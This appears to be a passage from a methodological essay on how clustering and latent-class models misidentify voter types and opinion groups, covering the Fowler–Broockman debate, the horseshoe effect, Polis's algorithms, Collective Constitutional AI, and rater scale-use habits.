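Fowler and colleagues defined "moderates" as the middle third of the ideological type. Moderates therefore make up about a quarter of all respondents whatever their views, and the group's size results from the definition. The substantive claim is that moderates hold centrist views on individual issues. This matters to campaigns because moderates and idiosyncratic respondents responded more than liberals and conservatives to who was standing for the House of Representatives. A party can win moderates over with centrist policies if they agree on those policies, but may have no single offer that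 suits them if they hold strong views in different directions.

Three checks supported this interpretation:

1. Two of the 133 questions in the 2010 sample concerned the minimum wage. One proposed abolishing it and the other raising it to $15 an hour. Moderates were the most likely to reject both, as centrists should. Inattentive respondents were about equally likely to give any of the four combinations of answers, although there were only ten of them.
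2. For 2,584 respondents in 2014, Fowler and colleagues had answers to extra questions that the model had not used. They called an answer extreme if fewer than 35% of people gave it. Moderates gave extreme answers much less often than liberals or conservatives did, while inattentive respondents gave them most often.
3. On 14 policy questions from 2016 to 2018, moderates always fell between liberals and conservatives. The idiosyncratic type followed no such order.

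The minimum-wage check is good evidence about one issue, because someone who rejects both proposals holds a position in the middle. An appendix, *Supplementary Information for “Moderates”*, extends the comparison to all pairs among the 133 questions, but most of those pairs concern different issues, so a consistent pattern is weaker evidence of centrism on either one. The second check benefits from using fresh questions, but an answer's popularity doesn't establish whether the policy is moderate or extreme. The third check shows little, because its 14 questions were among those used to build the scale that put moderates in the middle.

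The figures for the third check also suggest that members of the idiosyncratic type share a single outlook, conservative on abortion and liberal on wages. About 93% of them opposed using Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for abortions, compared with 58% of all respondents. Only 19% opposed raising the minimum wage, compared with 32% overall. If the type collected people with all sorts of unusual combinations of views, their differences would tend to cancel out, and these averages would be closer to the middle. Fowler and colleagues remark that many of these respondents may be liberal on economic policy and conservative on social policy.

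### A line against a point

Broockman and Lauderdale argue that the idiosyncratic type can hold only one such outlook. Suppose a survey has two economic and two social questions, and idiosyncratic respondents say yes to each economic question 90% of the time and to each social question 10% of the time. They would answer yes, yes, no, no with a probability of $0.9^4\approx0.66$. Someone with the opposite views would answer no, no, yes, yes, but idiosyncratic respondents would give those answers with a probability of only $0.1^4=0.0001$. A person in the middle of the left–right scale who is equally likely to say yes or no to each question would give them with a probability of $0.5^4=0.0625$, which is 625 times higher.

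A left–right scale describes the second person as badly as the first, but the model still places them at the centre because that is the least bad fit on the scale. The inattentive type, which treats answers as coin tosses, would fit them equally well in this small example. Real policies differ in popularity, though, and only a position on the scale can allow for that.

Geometrically, the ideological type is a line and the idiosyncratic type is a point. The equations show why. In the two-dimensional ideal point model, give every ideological respondent a second coordinate of 0, so that they all lie on the horizontal axis. Then put every idiosyncratic respondent at (0, 1) and choose the second weight of each question to reproduce their shared probability:

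$$\beta_{j2}=\Lambda^{-1}(\lambda_j)-\tilde\alpha_j$$

Apart from the few inattentive respondents, this is the model Fowler and colleagues fitted. In their appendix, they give the construction and credit Lauderdale with first pointing it out to them. The software can move the line and the point wherever they fit best, but a line passes close to far more people than a point does. The size of the ideological type therefore depends partly on the shapes the researchers gave the types.

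To illustrate this, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 2,500 voters with positions on two related dimensions and 100 survey questions. Voters who were liberal on the first dimension and conservative on the second came out as idiosyncratic. Those with the reverse combination were just as far from the line, but came out as ideological, and often as moderates. When the simulation was repeated, the idiosyncratic group appeared sometimes on one side of the line and sometimes on the other. In the real surveys, the group also leaned conservative in some years and liberal in others.

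Their main simulation measured the size of the problem. It had 15 issue domains with five questions each, and three populations of 5,000 people. In the first population, a person's views in one domain had no connection with their views in any other. In the second, a general ideology accounted for half of the variation in each domain, and in the third it accounted for all of it. By construction, a third of the true views in every population were moderate. The model classified the 15,000 people as follows:

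| True population | Ideological | Idiosyncratic | Moderate (part of the ideological type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general ideology | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Half from ideology | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Entirely from ideology | 94% | 6% | 18% |

Three quarters of the people with no general ideology ended up in the ideological type, and they were more than twice as likely as true ideologues to be labelled moderate. Their liberal answers in some domains and conservative answers in others average out near the centre of the scale, so the error is largest among the people Fowler and colleagues most wanted to identify.

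In another simulation, Broockman and Lauderdale added a group of libertarians who all held the same views. The model put every libertarian in the idiosyncratic type. It classified 97% of the people without a general ideology as ideological, and 81% as moderates. A third simulation followed Converse and linked opinions through attitudes toward 25 social groups. The model classified 90% of those respondents as ideological.

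The error depends heavily on the questionnaire. With one question on each of 20 issue domains, the model misclassified only about 9% of people without a general ideology. Their answers were then unconnected, as the idiosyncratic type requires. With ten questions per domain, it misclassified 79%. Several questions on one topic create links between answers, and of the three types, only the ideological one allows for links. An analyst could therefore appear to find more ideological voters by asking more questions about each issue.

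These simulations assume particular kinds of voters, and real voters may be different. The most informative test avoids that problem by staying close to the original surveys. For each survey, Broockman and Lauderdale fitted a single bell-shaped distribution of opinions, with no types and no requirement that opinions follow one dimension. They then drew five artificial data sets from it, each with the same number of respondents, missing answers, policy popularity and correlations between questions as the real survey. When the model sorted respondents in this one-population simulation, it put nearly the same share in the ideological type as it had in the real survey. The shares therefore depend almost entirely on correlations, which can be identical with and without types, as the previous section showed.

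The 73% figure is therefore not evidence that 73% of Americans belong to a distinct ideological type. It also cannot show how many people with middling scores are true centrists. The critique does not rule out that there are many, because a model that cannot distinguish between two explanations is not evidence for either.

### A second dimension

Fowler and colleagues had considered part of this objection in their appendix. They let ideological respondents have positions in two dimensions and fitted the new model to the 2010 sample with 133 questions. The share of idiosyncratic respondents fell from about 23% to 9%, and almost everyone who changed type became ideological. They concluded that their original model, if anything, understated how many people have views that fit a spatial model. Broockman and Lauderdale thought the result showed the original problem getting worse, because the ideological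 type was now a plane, which passes close to even more people than a line does, while the idiosyncratic type was still a point.

Broockman and Lauderdale have the stronger argument. A two-dimensional model can accurately describe someone with liberal economic and conservative social views, but nobody can work out that person's view on abortion from a single left–right score. The better fit of a two-dimensional model therefore doesn't support the claim that people in the middle of a one-dimensional scale hold centrist views.

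The appendix also compares how well the models predict answers that researchers held back from the fitting. Its measure, *perplexity*, would be 2 if the model could do no better than a coin toss, and falls towards 1 as predictions improve. One divided by the perplexity is roughly the probability that the model gives to a typical answer. In the 2010 sample the results were:

| Model | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual answer |
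|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one set of probabilities | 1.84 | 54% |
| One dimension, with three types | 1.58 | 63% |
| Two dimensions, without types | 1.57 | 64% |
| Two dimensions, with three types | 1.56 | 64% |

Fowler and colleagues emphasise that the second dimension adds little. The table also shows that a model with a smooth two-dimensional population predicts people's answers about as well as a model with a line and two extra types. In the surveys from 2012 to 2018, the two models also stayed within 0.01 of each other. Predictive accuracy therefore gives almost no support to the types claim. It does strongly support the difference claim, because both models predict much better than one set of probabilities for everyone.

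### A straight line that comes out bent

A two-dimensional map of opinion can be misleading. When Fowler and colleagues plotted the 2010 respondents in two dimensions, the positions formed a horseshoe-shaped curve. Such a curve often appears when people differ along only one dimension. In that case, the second axis may reflect a wrong assumption about how people's positions produce their answers.

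Persi Diaconis, Sharad Goel and Susan Holmes explained this *horseshoe effect* in 2008, using votes in the US House of Representatives from 2005. They studied multidimensional scaling, which places legislators on a map so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities in their votes as closely as possible. They showed that a single underlying order produces a horseshoe when the data are accurate only about short distances, so that all pairs of legislators beyond a certain distance apart look about equally different.

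Five legislators, A to E, are enough to show how this works. They stand in a row at equal intervals from left to right. Neighbours have a dissimilarity of 0.6, legislators two places apart 0.84, three places apart 0.94 and four places apart 0.97. On a straight line with steps of 0.6, A and E would have to be 2.4 apart, but their measured dissimilarity is only 0.97. The map can bring them closer together only by bending the line. Classical multidimensional scaling gives these positions:

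| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | −0.46 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Second axis | 0.29 | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.10 | 0.29 |

On the second axis, the far left and the far right have the same score, and the centre is at the opposite end. A commentator might name this axis "outsiders against the establishment", but it measures only distance from the middle of the first axis. The first axis is also misleading, because it places A and B only 0.10 apart, and D and E the same, but puts C 0.36 from its nearest neighbour. Although the five legislators are actually evenly spaced, a clustering algorithm with K set to three would sort them into a left pair, a right pair and a lone centrist.

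The effect also calls for some caution about the critique. Broockman and Lauderdale used two-dimensional maps to show where the idiosyncratic respondents lie in the real surveys, and part of the spread on those maps could be a single dimension that appears as a curve. Their simulations don't have this weakness, because the two researchers built separate issue domains into the simulated data.

An analyst can check for a horseshoe by plotting the second axis against the first. If people's second scores are closely predictable from their first, and either rise at both ends or fall at both ends, the second axis is probably not a separate dimension of opinion. Real centrists and extremists may still differ in other ways, but the analyst would need more questions to show it.

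### Better questions and repeated interviews

Broockman and Lauderdale conclude that settling the dispute requires different data, because no adjustment to the model could settle it with the existing answers. A yes-or-no question can't record a moderate view because it divides people at one point, so centrists always share an answer with people at one extreme. Questions with five or seven ordered policy options would let people choose the middle. Several yes-or-no questions about the same issue would also reveal moderate views, as the two on the minimum wage did.

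In earlier work cited by the critique, Broockman gave people detailed policy options and found that only 18% supported one between the two parties' positions on a typical issue. People with a mix of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives. Answers in people's own words also suggest that the middle is varied. Strength In Numbers (2026) describes a study in which Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party, then used a language model to cluster the descriptions. Most self-described moderates fell outside the centrist cluster, in others such as the left, the right or an "anti-system" group. This evidence is weaker because calling oneself a moderate is different from having a middling score, and these clusters need testing like any others. Their sizes also differed from those in an earlier, smaller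 study of the same kind.

The other remedy is to interview the same people repeatedly. Imagine a consistent conservative who gives one liberal answer, in favour of abortion rights. This may be a firm conviction or a slip. With a single interview, the model has only one term for everything that ideology doesn't explain:

$$y_{ij}=\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ stands for the opinion that the person expresses, on a continuous scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ contains both convictions and slips. With interviews at several times $t$, it splits into two parts:

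$$y_{ijt}=\beta_j(x_i-\alpha_j)+\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The new term $\nu_{ij}$ is the person's lasting departure from their ideology on issue $j$, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ changes from one interview to the next. If the conservative supports abortion rights every time, that opinion belongs in $\nu_{ij}$, whereas an answer that keeps changing belongs mostly in $\varepsilon_{ijt}$.

Two interviews are enough to estimate how large each part is across the population. Provided that the temporary parts are unrelated to each other and to the lasting part, the covariance between the two leftovers on an issue is

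$$\mathrm{Cov}(\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij1},\ \nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij2})=\mathrm{Var}(\nu_{ij})$$

Suppose the part of people's answers that ideology doesn't explain has a variance of 1 at each interview and a covariance of 0.4 between interviews. Lasting opinions then account for 40% of that variance, and the remaining 60% is temporary. This method can't distinguish a lasting opinion from a consistent misreading of the question, or a sincere change of mind from a noisy answer.

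In 2018, Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan applied a similar model to repeated interviews. According to the critique, they estimated that left–right ideology accounts for only about 25% of the lasting variation in opinion. Most of what people consistently believe would then be specific to particular issues. This figure doesn't directly contradict the 73% of Fowler and colleagues, which is a share of people rather than of variation. Everybody could rely a little on ideology and still hold many opinions independent of it. But with so much lasting variation outside ideology, a left–right score is a poor guide to what a person thinks about a given issue.

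Fowler and colleagues also used repeated interviews, but to check whether their types were stable. They classified 9,500 people separately in 2010, 2012 and 2014, and report that 94% of those in the ideological type in 2010 were still in it in 2012, though the percentages in their table imply 91%. Both figures are high largely because the model put about nine in ten of all these respondents in the ideological type each time. If the 2010 and 2012 classifications had been unrelated, 79% of people would have been ideological in both years, and the actual share was 82%. About half of those outside the ideological type in one interview were in it at the next. Left–right positions were much more stable than the types, with a correlation of 0.86 between 2012 and 2014 for people in the ideological type.

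To classify individuals reliably, Broockman and Lauderdale recommend a survey that asks many questions and repeats each of them. They note that no suitable data set is already available, although researchers could collect one. Such data would help show both how many people are ideological and whether those who depart from ideology do so in similar ways. If many people shared the same combination of lasting departures, such as support for both abortion bans and higher wages, that would suggest another dimension of opinion or a distinct type. If each person departed in their own way, the label "idiosyncratic" would be accurate, but it would describe people with nothing else in common.

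## How the way answers are collected shapes the groups

In the voter simulations, asking more questions about each issue made the same population look more ideological. The way researchers collect answers also affects clusters through which questions people skip, the order of the questions, and people's answering habits. Polis is a good case for studying these effects because its code is open, many organisers publish the votes, and its groups have played a part in legislation and the training of a language model.

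### From votes to a map

A Polis organiser writes a prompt and some opening statements, called seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software they develop turns the votes into groups:

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, coding agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0.
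2. It removes participants with fewer than seven votes and fills every empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. It applies *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions along which the rows differ most, and keeps the first two. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map.
4. It moves people who voted on few statements outwards, because the filled-in votes pull them towards the centre.
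5. It uses k-means to form 100 small clusters, and then again to combine these into two, three, four or five opinion groups.
6. It chooses the number of groups with the best *silhouette coefficient*, a measure of how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group.

Most of these choices favour speed and simplicity. The map updates while people vote, so Small and colleagues use a form of PCA that can start from the previous result. The 100 small clusters reduce the data sent to each screen. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, accepts that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns, but values it for being predictable and easy to interpret. The minimum of seven votes is less firmly justified. It keeps people with few votes from clumping in the middle of the map, but the project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number".

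The treatment of missing votes is the weakest step, and Small and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat ad hoc". PCA first subtracts the average vote on each statement, so a filled-in cell becomes zero and adds nothing to a person's position. Someone who votes on a fraction $f$ of the statements therefore lands at about $f$ times the distance from the centre that a full set of votes would give. The software multiplies this distance by $\sqrt{1/f}$, which leaves

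$$f\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{f}}=\sqrt{f}$$

Even after a square-root correction, a participant who votes on a quarter of the statements is placed half as far from the center as someone with the same opinions who votes on all of them. Small and colleagues chose the square root because a full correction relied too heavily on people's first few votes.

The size of this error depends on the kind of conversation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in conversations where organisers offered only a few, but on 15% where new statements kept arriving. If two people in one of these open-ended conversations hold identical opinions, but one votes on 15% of the statements and the other on 60%, the software will place the second about twice as far from the centre. If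 it reports three groups, the middle group may consist partly of people who left early, and a reader could easily mistake them for moderates.

The correction can also place people too far from the centre. Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first, which violates the assumption behind the correction. Suppose that only 25 of 100 statements divide people, and a participant votes on exactly those 25. Their position is already complete, but the software doubles its distance from the centre. The Computational Democracy Project points out that its algorithms can still find patterns when people haven't seen every statement, but some of those patterns may reflect how much people voted.

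### Who decides what people vote on

When a participant is ready for another statement, the software draws one at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\text{priority}=\left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

Here $a$ and $p$ are the estimated shares of people who agree and pass, $S$ is the number of votes so far, and $E$ measures how far from the centre the statement would place someone who agreed with it. The formula favours statements that are new, help locate people on the map, or may attract broad agreement.

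It also puts unpopular statements at a disadvantage. The software estimates $a$ by adding one to the number of agree votes and two to the total, then dividing the first by the second. After ten votes with no passes, a statement that everyone supports has $a=11/12$, and one with three supporters has $a=4/12$. All else being equal, the first is about 7.6 times as likely to appear next as the second, and 121 times as likely as a statement that everyone rejects. A minority's main concern can therefore receive few votes, which leaves less evidence that the minority exists.

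The rule for choosing statements has also changed over time. According to Gelauff, Polis chose statements with equal probability until January 2018, and a bug made it do so again between March 2025 and July 2026. So two otherwise identical consultations could have collected different votes because they took place in different years.

Organisers have even more influence, because they decide which statements enter the conversation. Gelauff found that they wrote a median of 23 seed statements before voting began and rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Participants disagreed with seed statements in 29% of votes, compared with 17% for statements by other participants. Seed statements may therefore affect the map more than the same number of participants' statements, because PCA gives more weight to statements that divide people. If nobody passes, a statement that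 splits people 60–40 has about five times the variance of one that splits them 95–5.

The number of statements about each topic also affects the groups. In a consultation about an AI assistant, suppose people disagree equally strongly about its price and its privacy rules, and their views on one are unrelated to their views on the other. If the organiser approves ten statements about price and five about privacy, participants' answers will differ more on price overall, and a clustering into two groups will divide them by price. If the counts are reversed, the same people will be divided by privacy. Removing near-duplicates reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide when two statements express the same idea.

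When people submit a statement, Polis records them as agreeing with it and never asks them to confirm this. Gelauff tested the assumption that they agree by predicting each submitter's opinion from their earlier votes and from how other people's votes on those earlier statements correlated with their votes on the new one. The method produced a usable score for 6,980 of 14,105 submitted statements, and predicted that the submitter would disagree with 18.5% of those 6,980.

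The predictions may be mistaken, so this does not prove that 18.5% of the recorded votes are wrong. On average, authors' earlier votes fitted their own statement better than the next statement they voted on, which is consistent with most authors meaning what they write. But someone might submit an opponent's view to see how others respond, and Polis would count them as a supporter. The effect on most groups is probably small, because only about 16% of participants submitted a statement.

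### Two groups or more

The best-known Polis conversation, held in Taiwan in 2015, was about regulating Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part. After moderation and the seven-vote minimum, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained, and the software divided the participants into two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against it. The first direction on the map accounted for 22% of the variance in votes and the second for only 6.2%, so attitudes to Uber dominated the result.

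Recruitment may have sharpened the division, because the organisers invited Uber drivers and taxi drivers as well as the general public. The second direction, which Small and colleagues link to attitudes towards regulation, also needs cautious interpretation. They observe that the strongest opponents of regulation tended to be firmly for or firmly against Uber, so people at both ends of the first direction had similar scores on the second. The horseshoe effect produces the same pattern when opinions differ along a single line.

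These doubts hardly affect the conversation's achievement, which was to find statements that both sides supported, such as requiring liability insurance for drivers. Organisers can look for such statements whether the two sides are distinct types or two halves of a continuum.

Polis cannot report that a conversation has no groups. For each participant, the silhouette coefficient uses the average distance $a$ to the rest of their group and the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

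$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette formula needs at least two groups, so the software tests only two to five. Suppose people's opinions are spread evenly along a line. Cutting the line into two equal groups gives an average silhouette of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for three groups, 0.57 for four and 0.56 for five. The software would report two groups, with a score that many analysts would take as a sign of real structure.

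Two is also the most common result in practice. Gelauff compared the number of groups that Polis had reported with the number that resulted from clustering the final votes afresh:

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Clustered afresh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Conversations | 114 | 112 |

The number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations where he could compare the two, rising in 33 and falling in 9. The main reason is that Polis starts each update from the previous map and groups, and adopts a new number of groups only after it has come out best four times in a row. This keeps the display stable, but it makes the final groups depend on the order in which people voted. Random starting values had little effect, since six runs of the clustering with different values gave identical results in 97.8% of cases.

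The published data contain only the final state of each conversation, so Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes. He cautions that his own numbers are not necessarily better than the ones Polis reported. They come from the same silhouette rule and the same restriction to between two and five groups, so they also cannot show that a conversation has no groups. When the same votes can give two groups or four, depending on when they arrived, neither number is good evidence of how many communities took part. Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own analysis after voting ends.

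### Summaries that do not need groups

In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects to three steps in Polis. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data. Because k-means minimises the total squared distance from people to the centres of their groups, it can place some people in a group whose centre is far from their views.

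The first objection is partly about wording, since a filled-in average affects a person's position only indirectly, by pulling people with few votes towards the centre. The third objection is the most serious for a democratic tool, because a small minority with unusual views may end up inside a large group, and a summary of that group will misrepresent them. Grossi points to clustering methods that add fairness requirements, but those methods also divide people into groups, so using them doesn't show whether the groups exist.

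Another approach chooses a representative set of statements without forming any groups. In one version that Grossi describes, each participant adds 1 point to a set's score for the first statement in it that they support, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Suppose that seven people support three statements about safety, three other people support three statements about cost, and a summary has room for three statements. Three safety statements score $7\times(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13)\approx12.8$ points. Two safety statements and one cost statement score $7\times1.5+3\times1=13.5$, the highest possible total. The smaller camp therefore gets one of the three statements without anyone having to identify it as a camp.

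In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, Venkat (2024) tested a method from computational social choice in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants consistently felt that its summaries represented their concerns better than those from Polis's current methods. The trial did not test whether the Polis groups were real, but its result weakens the practical case for using them, since producing fair summaries is one of their main purposes.

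Some organisers need groups for practical reasons, such as seating people at tables. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025) placed participants in a citizens' committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, on a two-dimensional map according to their votes on arts projects. They then cut the map into six "pizza slices" of six or seven people each. Participants first talked with others who had voted similarly, then with a more varied group. The slices are about the same size because the discussions required it, so people are unlikely to mistake them for natural communities.

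Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue more broadly that the collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to represent it. They recommend treating the output of tools like Polis as a compass that can guide discussion without determining its outcome. This is a reasonable defence of using Polis to start a conversation, but it offers much less support for using the groups to determine which opinions count.

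### Principles for a language model

The groups had that kind of influence when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to draft a *constitution*, a written list of principles for training a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for an AI chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, but included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.

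Participants submitted 1,127 statements, 275 of which remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Each person voted on about 14% of the final statements on average, so most entries in the table used to find the groups were averages filled in for missing votes. Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. Their total of 1,094 is more than the number of participants the paper reports.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement:

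$$\text{consensus}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

They went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles.

Multiplying the shares protects the smaller group, because a statement needs support from both groups to score well. It also gives each member of the smaller group more influence. When the same share of each group supports a statement, one more supporter in the group of 386 raises the score 1.8 times as much as one more in the group of 708.

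The number of groups therefore affects which statements rank highest. Take two invented statements near the cutoff. Everyone in the larger group A, or nearly everyone, supports the first, while the second is equally popular in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B | All participants | Score with two groups | Score if A is split in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 98% | 73% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
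| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | 0.64 |

With two groups, the second statement passes the cutoff and the first narrowly misses it. If the software had split group A into two halves with the same opinions, the first statement would have ranked above the second, as it would in a simple vote. This could realistically happen, because rerunning the clustering often changes the number of groups in Polis conversations.

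In this case, the groups probably made little difference to most of the principles. The typical statement had a gap of 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed, and when nearly everyone agrees, different groupings give similar rankings. The groups mattered more for contested statements. Huang and colleagues list two that missed the cutoff because they lacked consensus between the groups. One would have put the common good above individual rights, and the other would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. The votes are public, so anyone can rank the statements by overall agreement, or with three groups, and see which principles would change.

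Huang and colleagues also trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The comparison was between whole constitutions, so it can't show whether selecting statements by group improved the model.

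### Habits that look like opinions

All these steps assume that an answer expresses an opinion. But answers also depend on how readily people agree, how carefully they read and how harshly they rate. Clustering algorithms group people with similar answers whatever the reason for the similarity, so shared answering habits can produce a cluster even when the people in it don't share opinions. Repeating the survey may not reveal the mistake, because people bring the same habits to it.

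A general tendency to agree is a particular concern in Polis, where four in five statements get more agreement than disagreement. In Gelauff's data, the median participant agreed with 61.5% of the statements they voted on. A tenth of participants agreed with no more than about 21%, and at least a tenth agreed with all of them. Part of this spread comes from people who cast only a few votes, and part from real opinions. But if some people agree with almost anything, the software may split people who hold much the same views into a group of enthusiasts and a group of sceptics.

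Statements that point in opposite directions can separate the tendency to agree from opinion. Suppose that a person's chance of agreeing with statement $j$ is

$$0.5+d_jc+t$$

where $c$ is how cautious the person is, $t$ is their tendency to agree, and $d_j$ is 1 if the statement favours caution and −1 if it favours boldness. If caution and the tendency to agree are unrelated, the covariance between the answers to two statements is

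$$d_jd_k\,\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(t)$$

When every statement favours caution, the covariance between answers to two statements is the sum of the variance in caution, $\mathrm{Var}(c)$, and the variance in the tendency to agree, $\mathrm{Var}(t)$, so no analysis can separate them. When some statements favour caution and others oppose it, the tendency to agree still raises every covariance, but caution raises the covariance for statements in the same direction and lowers it for statements in opposite directions. For example, if the covariance is 0.06 for statements in the same direction and −0.02 for statements in opposite directions, then $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ is 0.04 and $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ is 0.02. A third of the apparent consistency in people's caution would come from the tendency to agree.

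The seed statements for the public constitution included a pair suited to this check, one about collective welfare and one about individual liberty. Someone who agrees with both is probably agreeing out of habit or not reading closely. But if the software had shown statements at random, only about 2% of participants, or 20 people, would have voted on both. An organiser who wants to use the check needs to show both statements to everyone.

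Careless answers can form a cluster of their own. Suppose that 90% of raters read 20 statements carefully and agree with each one 85% of the time, while the other 10% answer at random. A random answerer is about 840 times as likely as a careful one to agree with exactly ten statements. Even though random answerers are rare, a mixture model would therefore give someone with ten agreements a 99% probability of belonging to the random type. The analyst would see a small, sharply defined class whose members split evenly on every statement, and might call them "the ambivalent". The voter model in the previous section included an inattentive type for this reason. Polis records when people vote, so an analyst can check whether one group answered unusually fast. The median first visit in Gelauff's data lasted four minutes and included 28 votes.

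Numerical ratings introduce another problem, because people use the same scale differently. Imagine three raters who score four responses from 0 to 100:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Omar | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Petra | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Nora and Omar rank the responses in the same order, and Petra ranks them in the reverse order. But Nora's and Omar's scores are 80 apart, while Nora's and Petra's are 45 apart, so k-means with two clusters would put Nora and Petra together. The clusters would separate generous raters from a harsh one and hide the disagreement about which responses are best. The strict and lenient annotators in the first section may have differed in a similar way.

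Real raters of AI responses show such differences. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people from PRISM, a public data set in which participants from 75 countries scored responses from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences predicted the scores, and Raj then fitted a separate line for each person:

$$\text{score}=\alpha_j\times\text{predicted reward}+\beta_j$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ measures how much of the scale person $j$ uses, and the offset $\beta_j$ measures how generously they score. The method moves each person's line towards the average line to avoid overfitting people with few ratings. Compared with one line for everyone, these personal lines reduced the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Much of the gain remained even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the responses, and that part could only have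 come from differences in people's general level of scoring.

The model correctly predicted which of two responses a person preferred 68.3% of the time, both before and after the correction. This accuracy could not change, because an upward-sloping linear correction keeps responses in the same order. Differences in how people use the scale can therefore create clusters in ratings without affecting any paired choice.

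Demographic information would not have solved the problem. Of six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation, only gender had a clear association with the calibration, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in people's offsets. Subtracting each person's average score is a simpler correction, but some people give low scores because they think all the responses are bad, and subtracting their average removes that opinion along with their scoring habit.

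### Separating values from habits

Asking people to choose between two responses avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but their choices still reflect tastes in length and format as well as values. Cautious responses often contain warnings, which make them longer. Someone who likes short answers may therefore keep choosing the less cautious response and end up in a cluster labelled as people who value freedom over safety.

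A researcher can separate the two by writing four responses to each prompt: cautious and short, cautious and long, bold and short, and bold and long. Suppose that one rater gives these average scores:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 50 |
| Bold | 60 | 40 |

This rater mildly prefers caution and strongly prefers brevity, scoring cautious responses 10 points higher on average than bold ones and long responses 20 points lower than short ones. If the data contained only long cautious responses and short bold ones, the rater would score the bold response 60 and the cautious one 50, and an analyst would wrongly infer that the rater prefers boldness.

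In the full design, each rater scores all four versions for about ten prompts and makes some paired choices. Ten of the pairs appear twice, with the responses swapping sides the second time. A rater who repeats their choice 90% of the time has a 93% chance of picking the same response both times in at least eight of the ten pairs. Someone choosing at random has about a 5% chance, and someone who always picks the response on the left will match none.

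The researcher can calculate each rater's average score, consistency, and preferences for caution and length, and compare these across clusters. If the clusters differ in length preference or average score but hardly in caution, their labels should not refer to values. A cluster that appears in the ratings but not in the paired choices probably reflects how people use the scale, provided there are enough choices to detect it.

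The four versions are hard to write well because making a response longer can easily add new reasons or change its tone. A separate set of raters should therefore check that the short and long versions are equally cautious. A preference for short answers is real, and a developer may want to serve it, but it isn't evidence of a shared moral outlook.

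## What topic models teach about naming and checking clusters

After finding how the clusters differ, an analyst still has to put the difference into words. Researchers who analyse large collections of text face the same task, and they have run experiments on how well people understand the groupings that software makes and the names that analysts give them.

A *topic model* finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word, and the model treats each document as a blend of topics. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) gives examples from the New York Times, including one topic with high probabilities for "computer", "technology", "phone" and "internet", and another with high probabilities for "film", "theater", "director" and "stage". The software outputs only numbers, so a researcher reads the most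 probable words, and perhaps some of the documents, and names the topics "technology" and "performing arts".

Preference clusters are produced in much the same way as topics. A topic's word probabilities correspond to a latent class's answer probabilities, and documents correspond to raters. But a document can combine several topics, while a latent class model assumes that each rater belongs to one class. Neither method has an answer key, and a person names the topics or classes after seeing the fitted results.

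### Spotting the intruder

Chang and colleagues used a word game to test whether a topic makes sense. They took the topic's five most probable words, added an "intruder" that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six words, and asked people which one didn't belong. Most people would pick out "apple" from a list with dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. If the topic has no recognisable theme, people have to guess, and one in six will be right by chance.

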